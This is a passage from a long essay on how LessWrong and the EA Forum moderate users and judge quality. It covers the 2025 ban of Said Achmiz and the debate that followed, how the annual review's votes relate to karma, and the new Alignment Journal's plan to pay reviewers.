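Deletion without a trace caused the most concern. Said Achmiz, one of the site's most active critics, asked for a public log of deletions and bans. The moderators liked the idea and built one.

### Different norms on one site

The larger plan was to let people with incompatible tastes share a website. Raemon (2018), in *Meta-tations on Moderation*, took the idea from a thought experiment by Scott Alexander. Several factions are fighting over how to run a country when someone discovers an archipelago of empty islands. Each faction can then settle its own island and live by its own rules. On LessWrong, each author's posts would be an island, but everyone could read them.

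Raemon worried that much good discussion had moved to Facebook, private documents and unrecorded conversations. He preferred Facebook threads because people there helped improve half-formed ideas, while LessWrong commenters often attacked parts that didn't matter. He accepted that letting authors delete comments would scare off some critics, but thought that authors who couldn't have the conversation they wanted might not start one, or might start it where the critics couldn't see it.

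A banned critic could still write a separate post. Raemon admitted that some readers would then see only the original and think its ideas were more widely accepted than they were. He thought it was good that critics would have to earn their own readers, since this would encourage careful criticism over quick objections. But requiring a separate post also favors critics who write well and have time to spare, even though many useful objections are only two sentences long.

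### Wei Dai's objection

In mid-2025 Wei Dai, a long-time contributor, returned to the 2018 announcement to argue against the whole system. Dai thought it put too much of a burden on authors, who have to judge their critics just when they are most likely to be biased and are tempted to silence the most effective ones. Dai had more or less resolved never to ban anyone, and didn't quite trust people who thought they could use the power to ban fairly.

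A moderator replied that a ban doesn't silence anyone, because the critic can write a post, which more people will see than a comment deep in a thread. Dai answered that a ban does silence the critic where readers of the original would look, and may discourage other critics too. Dai also asked what the author would gain from a ban that neither hid nor discouraged criticism.

A ban may give the author some peace. A second moderator, who did worry about suppressing criticism, pointed out that some people are extremely unpleasant to deal with, and that having to make a case to the moderators each time would put many authors off. This moderator suggested showing critical posts prominently above the comments, or giving authors a limited allowance of bans, with bans on high-karma users using up more of it. Someone else preferred an "ignore" button like the one on GreaterWrong, which hides a critic's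 comments only from the person who clicks it. That would give authors some peace, but it wouldn't help those who worry about what other readers will think.

The moderators' main practical argument was that control over comments would bring good writers back, but Yudkowsky, the most important case, later wrote that the moderation options had not attracted him back as he had hoped. He said he hadn't deleted what he saw as elaborate misinterpretations because he didn't expect the audience to sympathize. Habryka blamed this partly on the recurring arguments about moderation, which he thought made authors afraid to use their tools. Other writers may have come back because of the tools, but the team has not published any figures.

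### The Achmiz case

Achmiz had commented on LessWrong since 2010. He built GreaterWrong and a website for Yudkowsky's founding essays. He wrote few posts, but he often asked authors for definitions and examples and told them plainly when he found the answers inadequate.

Habryka banned Said Achmiz for three years in August 2025 and explained why in *Banning Said Achmiz (and broader thoughts on moderation)*. According to this account, the trouble went back to 2017, when a moderator told Achmiz roughly that he would be banned if he didn't change. He replied that he would rather leave than change, but he did neither, and the team didn't ban him. In 2018 the moderators formally warned him about asking authors to do a lot of work explaining themselves while doing little in return, and threatened to suspend him for a month if it happened again.

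In 2023 a long quarrel between Achmiz and Duncan Sabien, a prolific author, led Raemon to write a post that drew 560 comments. Raemon said both men were among the most complained-about users on the site, though he thought most of Achmiz's comments were reasonable and valued his resistance to fads. The team limited Achmiz to three comments per post per week for three months. Habryka had suggested paying Achmiz between $10,000 and $100,000 to comment differently or less often, since the staff time spent on the case had already cost about $10,000.

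The last dispute began in mid-2025, shortly before Dai's comment, when an author banned Achmiz from his posts. According to Habryka, Achmiz and others then called the author a coward on Achmiz's own page. By Habryka's count, four of the arguments about Achmiz over the years totaled about 192,000 words.

Raemon recalled Achmiz saying that he would not change his style, but would stop doing specific things if the moderators gave him specific rules. This worked for a while, but LessWrong's moderators mainly wanted him to change his manner, which is harder to turn into a rule. Srinivasan, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues found a similar limit on the Reddit debating forum r/ChangeMyView in *Content Removal as a Moderation Strategy* (2019). People may behave better after a bad comment even if nobody deletes it, so the researchers looked at users who kept commenting before a moderator deleted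 the offending comment. Deletion made these users less likely to break the rules again in the short term, but the researchers found no evidence that it improved their behavior in other ways.

### Habryka's argument for the ban

Habryka thought LessWrong could fail by becoming like LinkedIn, where people protect one another's reputations and never criticize anything, or by becoming a place where people sneer at everything and build nothing. He agreed with Achmiz's supporters that Achmiz helped prevent the first failure, but thought Achmiz was pushing the site towards the second.

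Habryka's explanation starts with his guess that an adequate reply to a critical comment usually takes about five times as long to write as the comment. At that rate, if a critic spends half an hour writing three comments, the author would need two and a half hours to answer them. This imbalance is fine when the two trust each other, but a hostile critic can use it to exhaust almost any author, however good the post is.

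Habryka thought an author who didn't reply would look defeated, because readers expect authors to defend their posts, while a critic can drop out of a conversation without losing anything. He quoted a 2020 comment in which Achmiz wrote that an author who doesn't answer simple requests for clarification "should be interpreted as ignorant". The moderators had said in that thread that authors have no such general obligation, but most people who received a comment from Achmiz had never read the thread.

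Votes were supposed to show authors what the community thought. Habryka believed that by about three replies deep, almost everyone still voting was either a moderator or one of a few very active users with a strong interest in Achmiz. He thought Achmiz's scores rose and the author's fell when the moderators didn't vote, and that scores swung wildly when they did, because everyone involved had votes that carried a lot of weight. An author might conclude that LessWrong as a whole was hostile. Habryka admitted that he hadn't looked at the voting records and wasn't sure he was right.

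He also thought that Achmiz's questions contained an accusation that Achmiz then denied making. To justify a severe penalty, he borrowed an argument from the economics of crime. If someone gains *G* from an offense and is caught with probability *p*, the punishment must exceed *G*/*p* to deter them. If moderators can prove only one case of veiled hostility in ten, they have to punish it ten times as heavily as if they caught every case. But the argument assumes that moderators punish only the guilty. Veiled hostility is hard to prove partly because an innocent question can look just like it, so moderators can punish an innocent person by mistake, and a heavier penalty makes that mistake more harmful.

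Habryka thought that letting authors ban Achmiz had not solved the problem, because Achmiz publicly condemned those who did. The 2023 rate limit was partly a response to these condemnations, which Habryka said resumed a few months after it ended. New authors also could not know whom they might want to ban. Habryka considered appointing a panel of judges but took personal responsibility instead, because he expected a panel to do the job halfheartedly. Users who disagreed could complain, leave, or try to persuade Yudkowsky or Lightcone's board to replace him.

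### Davis's reply

Zack M. Davis, a friend of Achmiz who has written more than 100 posts on LessWrong, published an 18,000-word reply, *Comment on “Banning Said Achmiz”*, on 30 May 2026. Habryka had reported that some users valued LessWrong because it forced them to get their arguments together, while others found it unrewarding because commenters tore apart minor points. Davis argued that a forum can't have one without the other, because it can only force people to get their arguments together if commenters point out what is wrong, including small things. He also noted that, in Habryka's account, the unhappy users didn't say the critics were mistaken.

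Davis's main complaint was that Habryka never asked whether Achmiz's criticisms were correct. One of Habryka's examples came from the comments on a 2018 post by Benjamin Hoffman, which used yeast to show how a good explanation can equip readers to deal with its subject. Achmiz quoted two of the post's remarks on education and added only "Hm." He meant that Hoffman was wrong to treat skills in adventure stories as a model for teaching real ones. He later disputed that the post would enable anyone to make good cider, citing instructions according to which simple methods give poor results. Habryka described these comments as dismissals and insinuations, but didn't discuss whether Hoffman's readers could make good cider. He also said Achmiz had made little intellectual effort in the rest of the thread, although at the time Habryka had called one of Achmiz's long comments there "great".

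This example shows why people disagreed so much about Achmiz. A commenter on Davis's post contrasted correcting a small slip in a mathematical proof, which is helpful, with objecting to "I need to fill my car with gas" because only the tank needs filling. The commenter thought "Hm." was closer to the second. Davis replied that authors who don't want criticism have a reason to describe real errors as quibbles. So the merits of an objection matter, but so does whether it responds to what the author meant, which a one-word comment leaves the author to work out.

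Davis agreed that asking a question usually takes less effort than answering it, but denied that this was a problem, arguing that honest authors benefit if a question exposes a mistake, that voters can downvote foolish questions, and that good answers tend to earn more karma than the questions do. This is a good reply if readers judge each exchange well, but it doesn't address Habryka's claim that hardly anyone is still voting by the time the author has answered twice.

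Davis also thought that Habryka had misrepresented what Achmiz believed about silence. On the same day as the 2020 comment, Achmiz explained that authors don't have to reply personally and that someone else could answer or link to an answer elsewhere. In 2023 he told people to "by all means downvote and ignore" comments they thought were bad. Davis added that no rule can stop readers from treating silence as evidence, because authors who can't answer a question are more likely to stay silent.

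An author's silence is stronger evidence that they have no answer when authors with good answers usually give them. Suppose authors without an answer always stay silent. If those with a good answer give it 80% of the time, silence is five times as likely from an author who has no answer as from one who does. If they give it only 20% of the time, because they are busy or tired of arguing, silence is only 1.25 times as likely. Davis is right that silence is evidence, but it becomes weaker evidence as critics demand more work. Readers who see one unanswered question, but not the twenty before it, will probably treat it as stronger evidence than it is.

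Davis proposed relying on a feature LessWrong already had, which let authors ban users from commenting on their posts. Eight users had banned Achmiz this way, and the software enforced the bans whether or not he approved. Davis thought it was reasonable for Achmiz to complain about the bans on Achmiz's own page, since someone who can no longer reply in a discussion may want to explain why. Davis also argued that the moderators could have done more to tell authors about the feature, and one user replied that they hadn't known it existed.

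Davis also found the objection to veiled hostility incoherent. Habryka had said he could handle open disdain better, but when Davis called the complaints "pathetic cry-bullying", Habryka warned that such language could get Davis banned elsewhere on the site. Davis concluded that the real offense was thinking badly of the wrong people. A less sinister explanation is that the moderators wanted critics to state their judgments openly without being insulting. Habryka would have avoided some of the confusion by explaining what that looked like.

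### Who was driven away

Habryka wrote in a footnote that many top authors had cited Achmiz as a main reason they did not want to post or comment. In an earlier discussion he had named Yudkowsky, Scott Alexander, Jacob Falkovich, Elizabeth Van Nostrand and himself, along with "dozens of others". Davis checked some of these names.

Alexander told Davis in July 2025 that he had no direct opinion of Achmiz and couldn't remember any personal experience with him, though he had heard Achmiz was very confrontational. Habryka replied that Achmiz's name had come up when he and Alexander talked about comment sections around 2019. Asked again in 2026, Alexander said he didn't remember and basically trusted Habryka. Falkovich had written in 2018 that his negative impression of Achmiz had turned positive once he learned Achmiz was disagreeable on purpose. Habryka thought Falkovich might have complained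 to him before then. Yudkowsky didn't respond to Davis.

Davis also found public complaints about Achmiz from five other people. Sabien had withheld a post from LessWrong because of him, and Van Nostrand thought it would be good if Achmiz left. Another author thanked the moderators for the ban. The remaining two disliked his comments. One of them opposed banning people from the whole site for causing discomfort, and the other said letting authors ban him seemed like a good solution.

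This leaves Habryka's claim about "many top authors" poorly supported, but it doesn't show that there were few. People often complain to moderators privately, and someone who stopped posting may never have explained why. Habryka said he would have made the same decision without any complaints from prominent authors, because he had seen enough of the comments himself. Davis replied that prominent authors would be expected to complain if the comments were so damaging, so the lack of confirmed complaints still counts against Habryka's theory.

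### The answers to Davis

Vaniver, a moderator who also sits on Lightcone's board, answered Davis at length. He said that the two sides mostly cared about the same things but weighed them differently. In his view, Davis and Achmiz gave no weight to some burdens on authors that he and Habryka took into account. He cited the Royal Society, the scientific society founded in seventeenth-century England, whose members took manners seriously because they needed people to keep attending meetings and supplying data. Another commenter added that its etiquette made criticism easier, because gentlemen could report that an experiment had failed for them without calling anyone a liar.

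Davis doubted that he could learn much about a website from seventeenth-century England. If anything, he said, the example better supported banning him than banning Achmiz, since Davis openly called people liars while Achmiz asked for examples. Vaniver admitted that he couldn't fully explain this.

Anna Salamon, whose 2016 plea had helped to inspire the relaunch, also replied. Salamon had found Achmiz's comments clearly useful and had felt safer in some discussions because of them, but accepted that the moderators had spent more time and morale on him than they could sustain, and supported their authority to ban him. As one compromise, Salamon suggested banning Achmiz from everyone's posts by default and letting authors who wanted his comments invite him back. This would have protected new authors without requiring them to know who he was, while allowing authors like Davis to keep receiving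 his criticism.

Habryka had said that Achmiz's way of commenting had a non-trivial chance of killing the site. Continuing the exchange in *Comment on "Banning Said Achmiz"*, Davis asked whether the site would really have died if the moderators had told people to downvote Achmiz and move on. He expected that a few marginal users would have left and most of the others would have got better at taking criticism. People could partly investigate this disagreement, but neither Habryka nor Davis has published the figures needed to settle it.

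### What anyone could check

Soon after the ban, a user called Sting asked in a post which top authors Achmiz had driven away. The post had 48 karma from 19 votes when Habryka removed it from the site's listings and turned it into a comment under his announcement. He said he didn't want the subject to keep coming back in separate posts, and that he had spent more than 60 hours on the announcement partly to avoid this. People could still answer the question there, but fewer would see it. Davis looked through 80 unlisted posts and found no comparable case of moderators unlisting an established user's post over the author's objections.

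Counting posts in the public record would be a better test than asking authors what they remember. Someone could find authors who had long exchanges with Achmiz and count their posts in the six months before and after. Authors often post less after a burst of activity, so the comparison group should be authors who had equally long critical exchanges with other people. If the authors who argued with Achmiz cut back much more, that would support Habryka. It would also be interesting to see whether the eight authors who banned Achmiz posted more afterwards, though they are too few to tell us much.

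The effects of the ban are harder to isolate because it came in the same year as the surge in visitors and machine-written submissions, and a few months before Inkhaven. One user who liked Achmiz's comments had predicted that a ban would reduce the site's value to them by about 5%. In 2026 they reported that its value had fallen, but they weren't sure how much of this was due to the ban. Another user said they rarely took part in a different community they liked because Achmiz was active there. Davis wrote that he would probably have taken a while to notice if Achmiz had left of his own accord. He was more worried that other critics would become cautious. One could look for this by comparing how often commenters asked for examples or disputed a claim before and after August 2025.

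Habryka's claim about voting would be the easiest to test. The moderators could count how many people voted at each level of reply, in threads with and without Achmiz, and publish the totals without revealing how anyone voted.

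## Whether the forums picked out good research

Habryka thought LessWrong would produce better work without Achmiz, and Davis thought it would produce worse. Finding out who was right would require a way to tell good posts from bad ones. Engagement, meaning how much people read, vote and comment, is probably the worst measure of quality, though it is the easiest to collect.

Engagement was one of the main figures that Sarah Cheng's team at the EA Forum tracked, although she found that drama drew the most engagement and the worst comments. If a technical post got five careful comments and a post accusing a charity of misconduct got 300 angry ones, a team that counted comments would score the accusation 60 times as high as the technical post.

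Cheng gave no figures for the quality of comments, so this is her own judgment. Her team had met every growth goal it set for 2025, so she wasn't making excuses for poor numbers. She had wanted to focus on a steady supply of good writing, mainly from a small group of strong contributors, but this didn't quite fit CEA's goals at the time. In 2026 she and Tremlett stopped pursuing growth on the forum. She also wrote that she no longer trusted the community to be good at correcting itself. If she is right, measures that rely on users' votes are less reliable too.

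### Curation

LessWrong's moderators use their own judgment to choose which posts to curate. They curate about three a week, or roughly 150 a year, while the annual review picks only 50, so at least two thirds of curated posts can't be among the review's winners. Curation is mostly a recommendation of what to read this week. It doesn't guarantee that anyone has checked the facts, as readers of the curated post on solar storms found out.

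LessWrong shows a prediction market's odds beside some posts, giving the chance that the post will reach the review's top fifty. Moderators curated *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), which the author adapted from a document for colleagues at the AI company Anthropic. It had 416 karma, about 15 times the average that Lightcone gave for that month's ordinary posts. The market put its chances at 25%, compared with roughly 1 in 100 for a typical post, so bettors evidently thought it would probably miss the top fifty despite its early success.

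### How the annual review works

One moderator justified the review by saying that LessWrong, like much of the internet, depends on people who are slightly bored at work. They tend to upvote exciting posts and comment on controversial ones. The review has them reassess posts that are one to two years old, to judge whether each has, in LessWrong's words, "continued to provide value after initial hype fades".

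*Are we full of bullshit?*, the announcement of the review of 2024's posts, describes the current procedure. Voters first score posts on the importance of their intellectual contribution. Posts with at least two positive votes go on to a month of discussion, during which people write reviews. Reviewed posts then enter a final vote, and the software requires voters to at least skim the reviews before they finish. The moderators treat the result as a strong guide to what to include in the year's best-of collection, but they can overrule it.

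Each voter has 500 points. A vote of strength 1 uses 1 point, strength 4 uses 10 and strength 9 uses 45, which fits the formula *n*(*n* + 1)/2 for a vote of strength *n*. A voter can cast eleven 9s, fifty 4s or five hundred 1s. Each extra step uses more points than the last, so it makes sense to cast a 9 only for posts that seem much more important than the rest.

One user thought 500 points was far too many because only very active users have read enough posts to use them all, which gives those users more influence. This user expected to have to raise some 1s to 4s to keep up. Another user noticed that a voter could add one point to each of 250 posts on a favorite subject and subtract one from each of 250 posts on a different subject.

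The review has grown a great deal since it began, according to Pace, in *2018 Review*, *Voting Results for the 2023 Review* and RobertM (2026), in *Voting results for the 2024 review*:

| Year of the posts | Posts written | Posts in the final results | People who wrote reviews | Voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | about 1,500 | 75 | 39 | 59 |
| 2023 | 6,264 | 209 | 100 | 408 |
| 2024 | 4,826 | 196 | 94 | 363 |

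Most posts drop out of the review at the nomination stage. Of the 4,826 posts from 2024, only 671 (about 14%) were nominated. Many of the others surely didn't deserve to go further, but some must be posts that hardly anyone saw. To help voters remember posts, the site lists the ones they have already read, voted on or commented on, so a post that left the homepage on its first day has little chance of being noticed later. The review is therefore a better way to demote popular posts than to find good ones that were overlooked.

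The written reviews are supposed to inform the final vote, but it is unclear how often they do. After the first review, Pace wrote that several of the written reviews had substantially changed his mind. RobertM said that at least one of Zack Davis's reviews had influenced his votes on the 2024 posts, but added that "not many reviews accomplished" this.

### Karma and the later vote

After the 2018 review, a user compared the posts' karma with their scores in the final vote and found a correlation of 0.36. It rose to 0.43 without one post that people had heavily downvoted because of who wrote it. The correlation between karma and rank in the vote was 0.46.

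The EA Forum has held a similar vote on the movement's first decade of writing. In *Effective Altruism The First Decade Forum Review*, voters could score a post as low as −9, meaning that it had a worse effect on the movement's thinking than almost anything else. Nathan Young compared the resulting ranking with karma, adjusted for the forum's growth, and got 0.47. This figure is rough because he had collected only the 371 posts with the most karma and gave any other post in the review's top 150 an arbitrary rank of 1,000.

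A correlation of 0.36 means that, of two posts picked at random from the 2018 review, the one with more karma would also have done better in the vote about 62% of the time. With a correlation of 0.47, this rises to about 66%, compared with 50% for random guessing. These percentages assume that karma and vote scores both roughly follow a bell curve.

Neither comparison used *early* karma. Both seem to have used a post's total at the time of the calculation, which includes votes from people who found the post much later, perhaps because of the review. Those votes would make karma look like a better predictor than it is. However, the 2018 comparison covered only posts that had passed nomination, so it left out most of the posts that nobody ever liked. Including them would probably have raised the correlation. LessWrong could avoid both problems by reconstructing every post's karma after its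 first week and checking how many of the top 50 that karma would have predicted.

In the 2018 data, the later vote rose fairly steadily with karma up to about 150 points, but the pattern was much less clear above that. One user took this as weak evidence that high-karma posts attract more votes simply because their karma is high. There can't have been many posts above 150, though, so the pattern may be due to chance.

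Even a high correlation would be weak evidence that either vote measures quality, because the same community casts both. Suppose LessWrong's users have a shared taste that has nothing to do with whether a post is right. If this taste accounts for half of the variation in karma and half of the variation in the later vote, and the rest is luck, the correlation between the two will be 0.5. That is higher than any of the figures above, even though neither vote would contain any information about quality. A low correlation isn't necessarily a bad sign either, because the review, which takes two months every winter, would be redundant if it always agreed with karma.

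The results also depend on who votes. In the review of 2020's posts, a calculator for Covid risk won by a wide margin, but among voters from the Alignment Forum, a draft report on when to expect powerful AI had a very large lead. One voter in another year said they often couldn't make an informed judgment about the AI posts because many were so technical. A high overall score for a technical post may therefore come partly from voters who found it appealing but couldn't evaluate it.

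### Popular posts that were wrong

In the comments on *Are we full of bullshit?*, one user argued that the review could not answer that question because it looked for good posts, whereas the way to find nonsense is to look for posts that people loved but that turned out to be false. The user compared this to the Wason selection task, a logic puzzle in which most people check the cases that could confirm a rule and forget the ones that could refute it. The user wanted an "anti-review" for the worst of LessWrong, though they expected unpleasant social consequences.

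Subtracting the review's results from the list of highly upvoted posts leaves the posts that people stopped endorsing. Someone replied that this already identifies the mistakes, but a post can end up on the list because someone refuted it, because it was about last year's news, or because nobody got around to reviewing it. The more serious problem is that a mistake the community still believes will do well in both votes and never appear on the list.

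The procedure also discourages some criticism. A critic who writes the first review of a post qualifies it for the final vote and brings it back to the frontpage, where its admirers may see it and vote for it. The critic could wait until someone else writes a favorable review, but that takes a lot of effort. One user suggested letting critics mark their reviews as critical, so that the reviews wouldn't count toward qualification.

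Critics of the winning posts fare better, because the site displays reviews with at least 10 karma next to those posts, so even readers who only skim the list see the main objection. The top post of 2023 was a paper on AI control, which is about using AI systems safely even if they are trying to get around the safeguards. A review by John Wentworth, displayed beside it, argues against that whole line of research. The organizer who announced the 2023 results said Wentworth's review had changed their views more directly than any other.

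Reviewers with specialist knowledge sometimes also check facts. A scientist who works on inducing meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm, reviewed a post about human biological enhancement. They found the biology largely accurate for its time, but said a claim about what laboratories could already do had been premature. A good referee would provide this kind of check, but here it depended on someone with the right expertise happening to review the post.

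### Judging the forums from outside

A better test would compare karma or review scores with a measure the community doesn't control. The EA Forum post *What is the relationship between impact and EA Forum karma* compared karma with separate estimates of how much good each post had done, and found a correlation of 0.4. But it covered only eight posts, so the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.9.

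*Towards Monosemanticity*, one of the best-known interpretability papers of 2023, came 74th in LessWrong's review for that year, 47 places below a guide to interior decorating. This one result is weak evidence about the forum's judgment, since anyone can find an embarrassing case by looking through the rankings afterwards. Voters may also have given the paper less credit because they had read it elsewhere and it owed little to LessWrong.

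A fairer rule is to take the ten highest-ranked posts of 2023. Only one, the AI control paper, reported experiments on AI systems. Another proposed using gene editing to make adults more intelligent. The rest included a public statement about the risk of extinction, Yudkowsky's call to shut down AI development, a discussion of when powerful AI might arrive, and several essays on how to think and argue. AI control became a research program large enough that Wentworth thought it worth opposing. But one success is weak evidence about the voters' judgment, and most of the other nine posts contain no result to replicate and give scientists no obvious reason to cite them.

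Two titles in the 2023 ranking announce an error or a problem in a particular earlier work. One concerned Yudkowsky's proposal for an AI that acts on humanity's idealized preferences, and came 205th. The other noted an error in *Inadequate Equilibria*, and came 113th. The team had used that book to draw people to the relaunched site in 2017, so this correction to a prominent work took more than five years to appear. Voters then thought it less important than a hundred other posts. They may have been right, since a small error in a good book can matter very little. An attack on nearly every argument for the usefulness of interpretability came 26th, so voters didn't object to criticism in general.

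A larger test would compare the position of every research paper in each year's ranking with how often other researchers had cited it three years later. Citations are also affected by fashion, and many would come from people who read LessWrong, but at least some would come from people who had never heard of it.

### Proposals for expert review

For years, alignment researchers have been asking for something more like peer review. In a proposal discussed in 2020 and 2021, one of them argued for a Journal of AI Alignment. Machine learning conferences were reluctant to take some of the field's theoretical work, and the Alignment Forum rarely gave feedback as deep as a referee's report or colleagues' comments on private drafts. Under the proposal, editors from the main alignment organizations would choose the reviewers, including at least one from a different part of the field, and the journal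 would publish the signed reviews with each paper.

Most objections were about prestige. A new journal would start with none, and one commenter had heard safety researchers dismiss papers because they had appeared in an obscure journal on artificial general intelligence. Another pointed out that mainstream conferences were becoming more open to safety papers, and advised waiting 18 months to three years, because a journal with too little prestige could draw criticism to the field. A third feared that a separate journal would further isolate safety researchers from the rest of AI. A former physicist doubted that peer review was worth copying, since the only useful comment they had ever received from a referee was about a typo in an equation.

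The proposer then suggested a cheaper scheme for the Alignment Forum itself. Anyone who reviewed a post would earn a token to spend on a review of their own work. Newcomers could earn their first token by writing a clear summary of someone else's research.

When people later discussed using the annual review for this purpose, an established researcher was unenthusiastic. The researcher said that comments on both forums seldom engaged with the details of a post, and that typical commenters didn't know enough machine learning to judge the details of a technical paper. The researcher expected reviews to repeat familiar disagreements about whether a kind of work was worth doing, and thought reviewers would have to reason better than the authors to catch their mistakes.

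Another user answered that reviewers only need to make different mistakes from the author. If an author missed ten errors in a paper, a less careful reviewer who overlooks different things might still find four of them, while a reviewer who learned the subject from the same posts as the author may find none. The researcher accepted the point in principle but still didn't expect forum reviewers to find much. They did review papers in detail themselves, but usually by writing to the authors privately, and guessed that making these reviews public would take perhaps ten times as much work. Some of the expert criticism that the forums seem to lack may therefore be in private messages.

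### The Alignment Journal

The field now has a journal, the Alignment Journal. In plans published in April 2026, its organizers wrote that online forums distribute research quickly but often provide no deep expert review for "anything but the very most popular work". They had no figures for this, and people starting a journal have a reason to believe it, but their claim matches what researchers had been saying on the forums for years.

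The organizers' main remedy is to pay reviewers. In one version of the plan, a reviewer gets $100 plus $20 a page, double that if the review is excellent, and another $100 for each week it arrives ahead of a four-week deadline. An excellent review of a 20-page paper, delivered two weeks early, would earn $1,200. The organizers thought an average of about $3,000 per paper was reasonable, given that a typical American research paper costs $50,000 to $200,000 to produce. They listed several risks, including that editors might overpay their friends, and said they would change or drop the payments if the payments had bad effects.

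One reviewer of each accepted paper can earn another $300 by writing a "reviewer abstract", which the journal prints beside the author's own. The reviewer describes the paper's strengths, weaknesses, relation to earlier work and likely audience. A karma score gives readers none of this information. But authors who can't get the wording changed may withdraw the paper, and the journal then publishes neither the paper nor the reviewer abstract. The harshest abstracts are therefore the least likely to appear. Readers also learn nothing about papers the journal rejects.

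The organizers had already tried this at ODYSSEY, a 2025 alignment conference. Reviewers there could earn $200 for a useful review, $400 for an excellent one and another $100 for an abstract, which came to about $850 per paper. The organizers had worried that authors and reviewers would fight over the abstracts, but there was very little conflict. The first reports arrived promptly and the later replies more slowly. These results are encouraging, but they are weak evidence that payment works, because the conference's deadlines may explain the prompt reports. When the organizers described the trial, they had not yet sent the payments or asked participants for feedback.

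The journal's judges are more independent of the forums than the annual review's voters, though not entirely. Its eight senior editors include professors at MIT, Stanford and University College London, but also Vanessa Kosoy, whom RobertM singled out for doing much of the work of reviewing LessWrong's 2024 posts.

Most of what appears on the forums will never reach the Alignment Journal's editors. According to the journal's scope statement, a paper's main claim should still matter if you removed any particular model, dataset or benchmark from it. The editors reject most position essays without review, along with experiments that don't advance theory, and are unlikely to consider work on AI governance. Of the ten posts LessWrong voters ranked highest for 2023, the AI control paper may be the only one with a chance at the journal.

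The journal began by inviting selected authors in September 2026 and opened to everyone in October, as MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026) announced in *The Alignment Journal*. That month the journal's website listed four papers under review, which needed nine reviewers in total and had three. Researchers can volunteer for a paper that interests them, much as they would choose a post to comment on, but an editor decides whether they know enough to review it.

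Submissions must normally already be public as preprints, and some of their authors will also have posted the work on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum. Once the journal has judged a few dozen such papers, its editors could compare the reviewers' ratings with the papers' forum karma. The comparison would be most useful if the reviewers hadn't seen the karma first.

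## Range of views and recruitment of researchers

Which papers a journal can review and which views a forum's voters can reward depend on who joined the field and who stayed, because someone has to submit the paper or hold the view on the forum.

A forum might have a wide range of views in one respect and a narrow range in another. Researchers who agree that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe can still disagree about how to prevent one. Other people reject that premise or think the usual arguments for it are confused. Researchers can also debate all of this among themselves while reading little work from neighboring fields.

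Someone who only reads LessWrong can't easily tell whether people who doubted its basic assumptions were persuaded or left. Suppose 100 people who are curious about alignment find the site, and 60 of them think its assumptions are plausible. If half of those 60 stay and a tenth of the other 40 do, the site gains 30 people who share the assumptions and four who don't. Then 88% of the new members share the assumptions, though nobody has changed their mind and no moderator has rejected anything. The figure would also be 88% if everyone had stayed and good arguments had persuaded 28 of the 40 doubters.

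### How people argue on LessWrong

Na and DeDeo (2022), in *The Diversity of Argument-Making in the Wild*, compared 5.8 million comments on the debating forum r/ChangeMyView with 708,807 comments on 25,841 LessWrong posts. They began with words that express doubt or certainty and used software to find words and two-word phrases that tend to occur together on r/ChangeMyView. The software sorted about 1,500 of them into six groups, which they named after the kind of argument each seemed to belong to. "Never said" and "completely irrelevant", for instance, suggest that someone is disputing a point's relevance or an assumption behind it.

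| Kind of argument | Share on r/ChangeMyView | Share on LessWrong | Effect on LessWrong karma, all subjects | Effect on LessWrong karma, AI discussions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance and assumptions | 14.4% | 7.4% | +0.02 | −0.15 |
| Definitions | 12.8% | 15.0% | −0.11 | 0.00 |
| Deduction and certainty | 11.2% | 18.1% | −0.17 | −0.04 |
| Causes and examples | 15.8% | 15.8% | +0.09 | −0.12 |
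| Probability | 16.1% | 20.7% | −0.37 | −0.01 |
| Personal experience | 29.6% | 23.0% | +0.54 | +0.32 |

The last two columns show how far the karma of comments that relied mainly on one kind of argument differed from the average, which was 3.53 overall and 3.13 in discussions of AI. In the AI column, only the difference for personal experience is clearly different from zero.

By this measure, LessWrong isn't unusually narrow. The chance that two randomly chosen arguments are of the same kind is about 18% there and 19% on r/ChangeMyView. Arguments about probability did badly with LessWrong's voters except when the subject was AI, even though the site teaches people to think in probabilities. Personal comments did best, but that group includes phrases such as "definitely agree", so voters may have been rewarding agreement as well as experience.

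Disputes about relevance and assumptions were half as common on LessWrong as on Reddit, and LessWrong voters didn't punish them overall. This is only weak evidence that the site tolerates dissent, because people can call a point irrelevant while sharing all of the author's important beliefs, or reject those beliefs by telling a story about their own work.

The study is most relevant to karma. Na and DeDeo published it in 2022, the year LessWrong introduced agreement votes on all new threads, so most or all of the votes they counted came from the older single-vote system. If the bonus for personal comments has shrunk since then, that would suggest agreement votes took over part of karma's role. The Reddit data are also a reason not to treat votes as a measure of persuasion. Users of r/ChangeMyView can mark a comment that changed their mind. Arguments about probability were 15% more likely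 than average to earn this mark but didn't get more upvotes.

### Subfields and shared assumptions

In *Researching Alignment Research*, Kirchner and colleagues (2022) studied the subjects of alignment writing by collecting work from several kinds of outlet and using software to group it by similarity, without choosing the groups in advance. They found five clusters. Most of the theoretical work was on the Alignment Forum, and most of the applied work was on the preprint server arXiv. The field was growing quickly, with several subfields developing in parallel.

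A cluster can contain any mixture of opinions. An essay in favor of a research program and one calling it useless have much the same vocabulary, so the software would probably put them in the same cluster. These results therefore show that the field had several subjects, but not how much people disagreed about any of them.

The split between outlets may reflect machine learning conferences' reluctance to accept theoretical work, which left theorists with fewer places to publish. The Alignment Forum's rules are another possible cause, though they are looser than those of its predecessor, which treated general advances in machine learning as off topic. The clusters don't show which explanation is right. Kirchner and colleagues also found a few very prolific authors, whose votes on the forums probably also carry extra weight.

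The Alignment Forum's practices affected much of the field because many people relied on it. *Unintentional AI safety research* cites a 2022 survey in which about half of the respondents called it their primary platform for sharing research.

In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues focused more on what the subfields have in common. They studied forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions, and argued that people interested in effective altruism, existential risk and AI safety had merged into one community. In their view, recruiting people and producing knowledge reinforce each other. They imagined a computer science student who joins a campus group, discovers the forums, chooses a career because of the discussions there, and later builds language models at a technology company while reading the forums' research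 posts in the evenings.

This is compatible with the five clusters, because people in different subfields can share the same moral premises. Ahmed and colleagues describe how the premises spread but don't count how many members reject them. They also treat the forums and career advice as one subject, so they can't attribute the result to any rule about posting or voting.

Someone posted the paper's abstract and introduction on LessWrong, where users could have disputed this description. The post drew three comments. One reader said the introduction was hard to read and didn't seem to have a main point, the poster explained that it wasn't their paper, and the third comment was about formatting. None of the commenters addressed the claim that they all belonged to one community, though this was only a single post.

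### Contact with AI ethics

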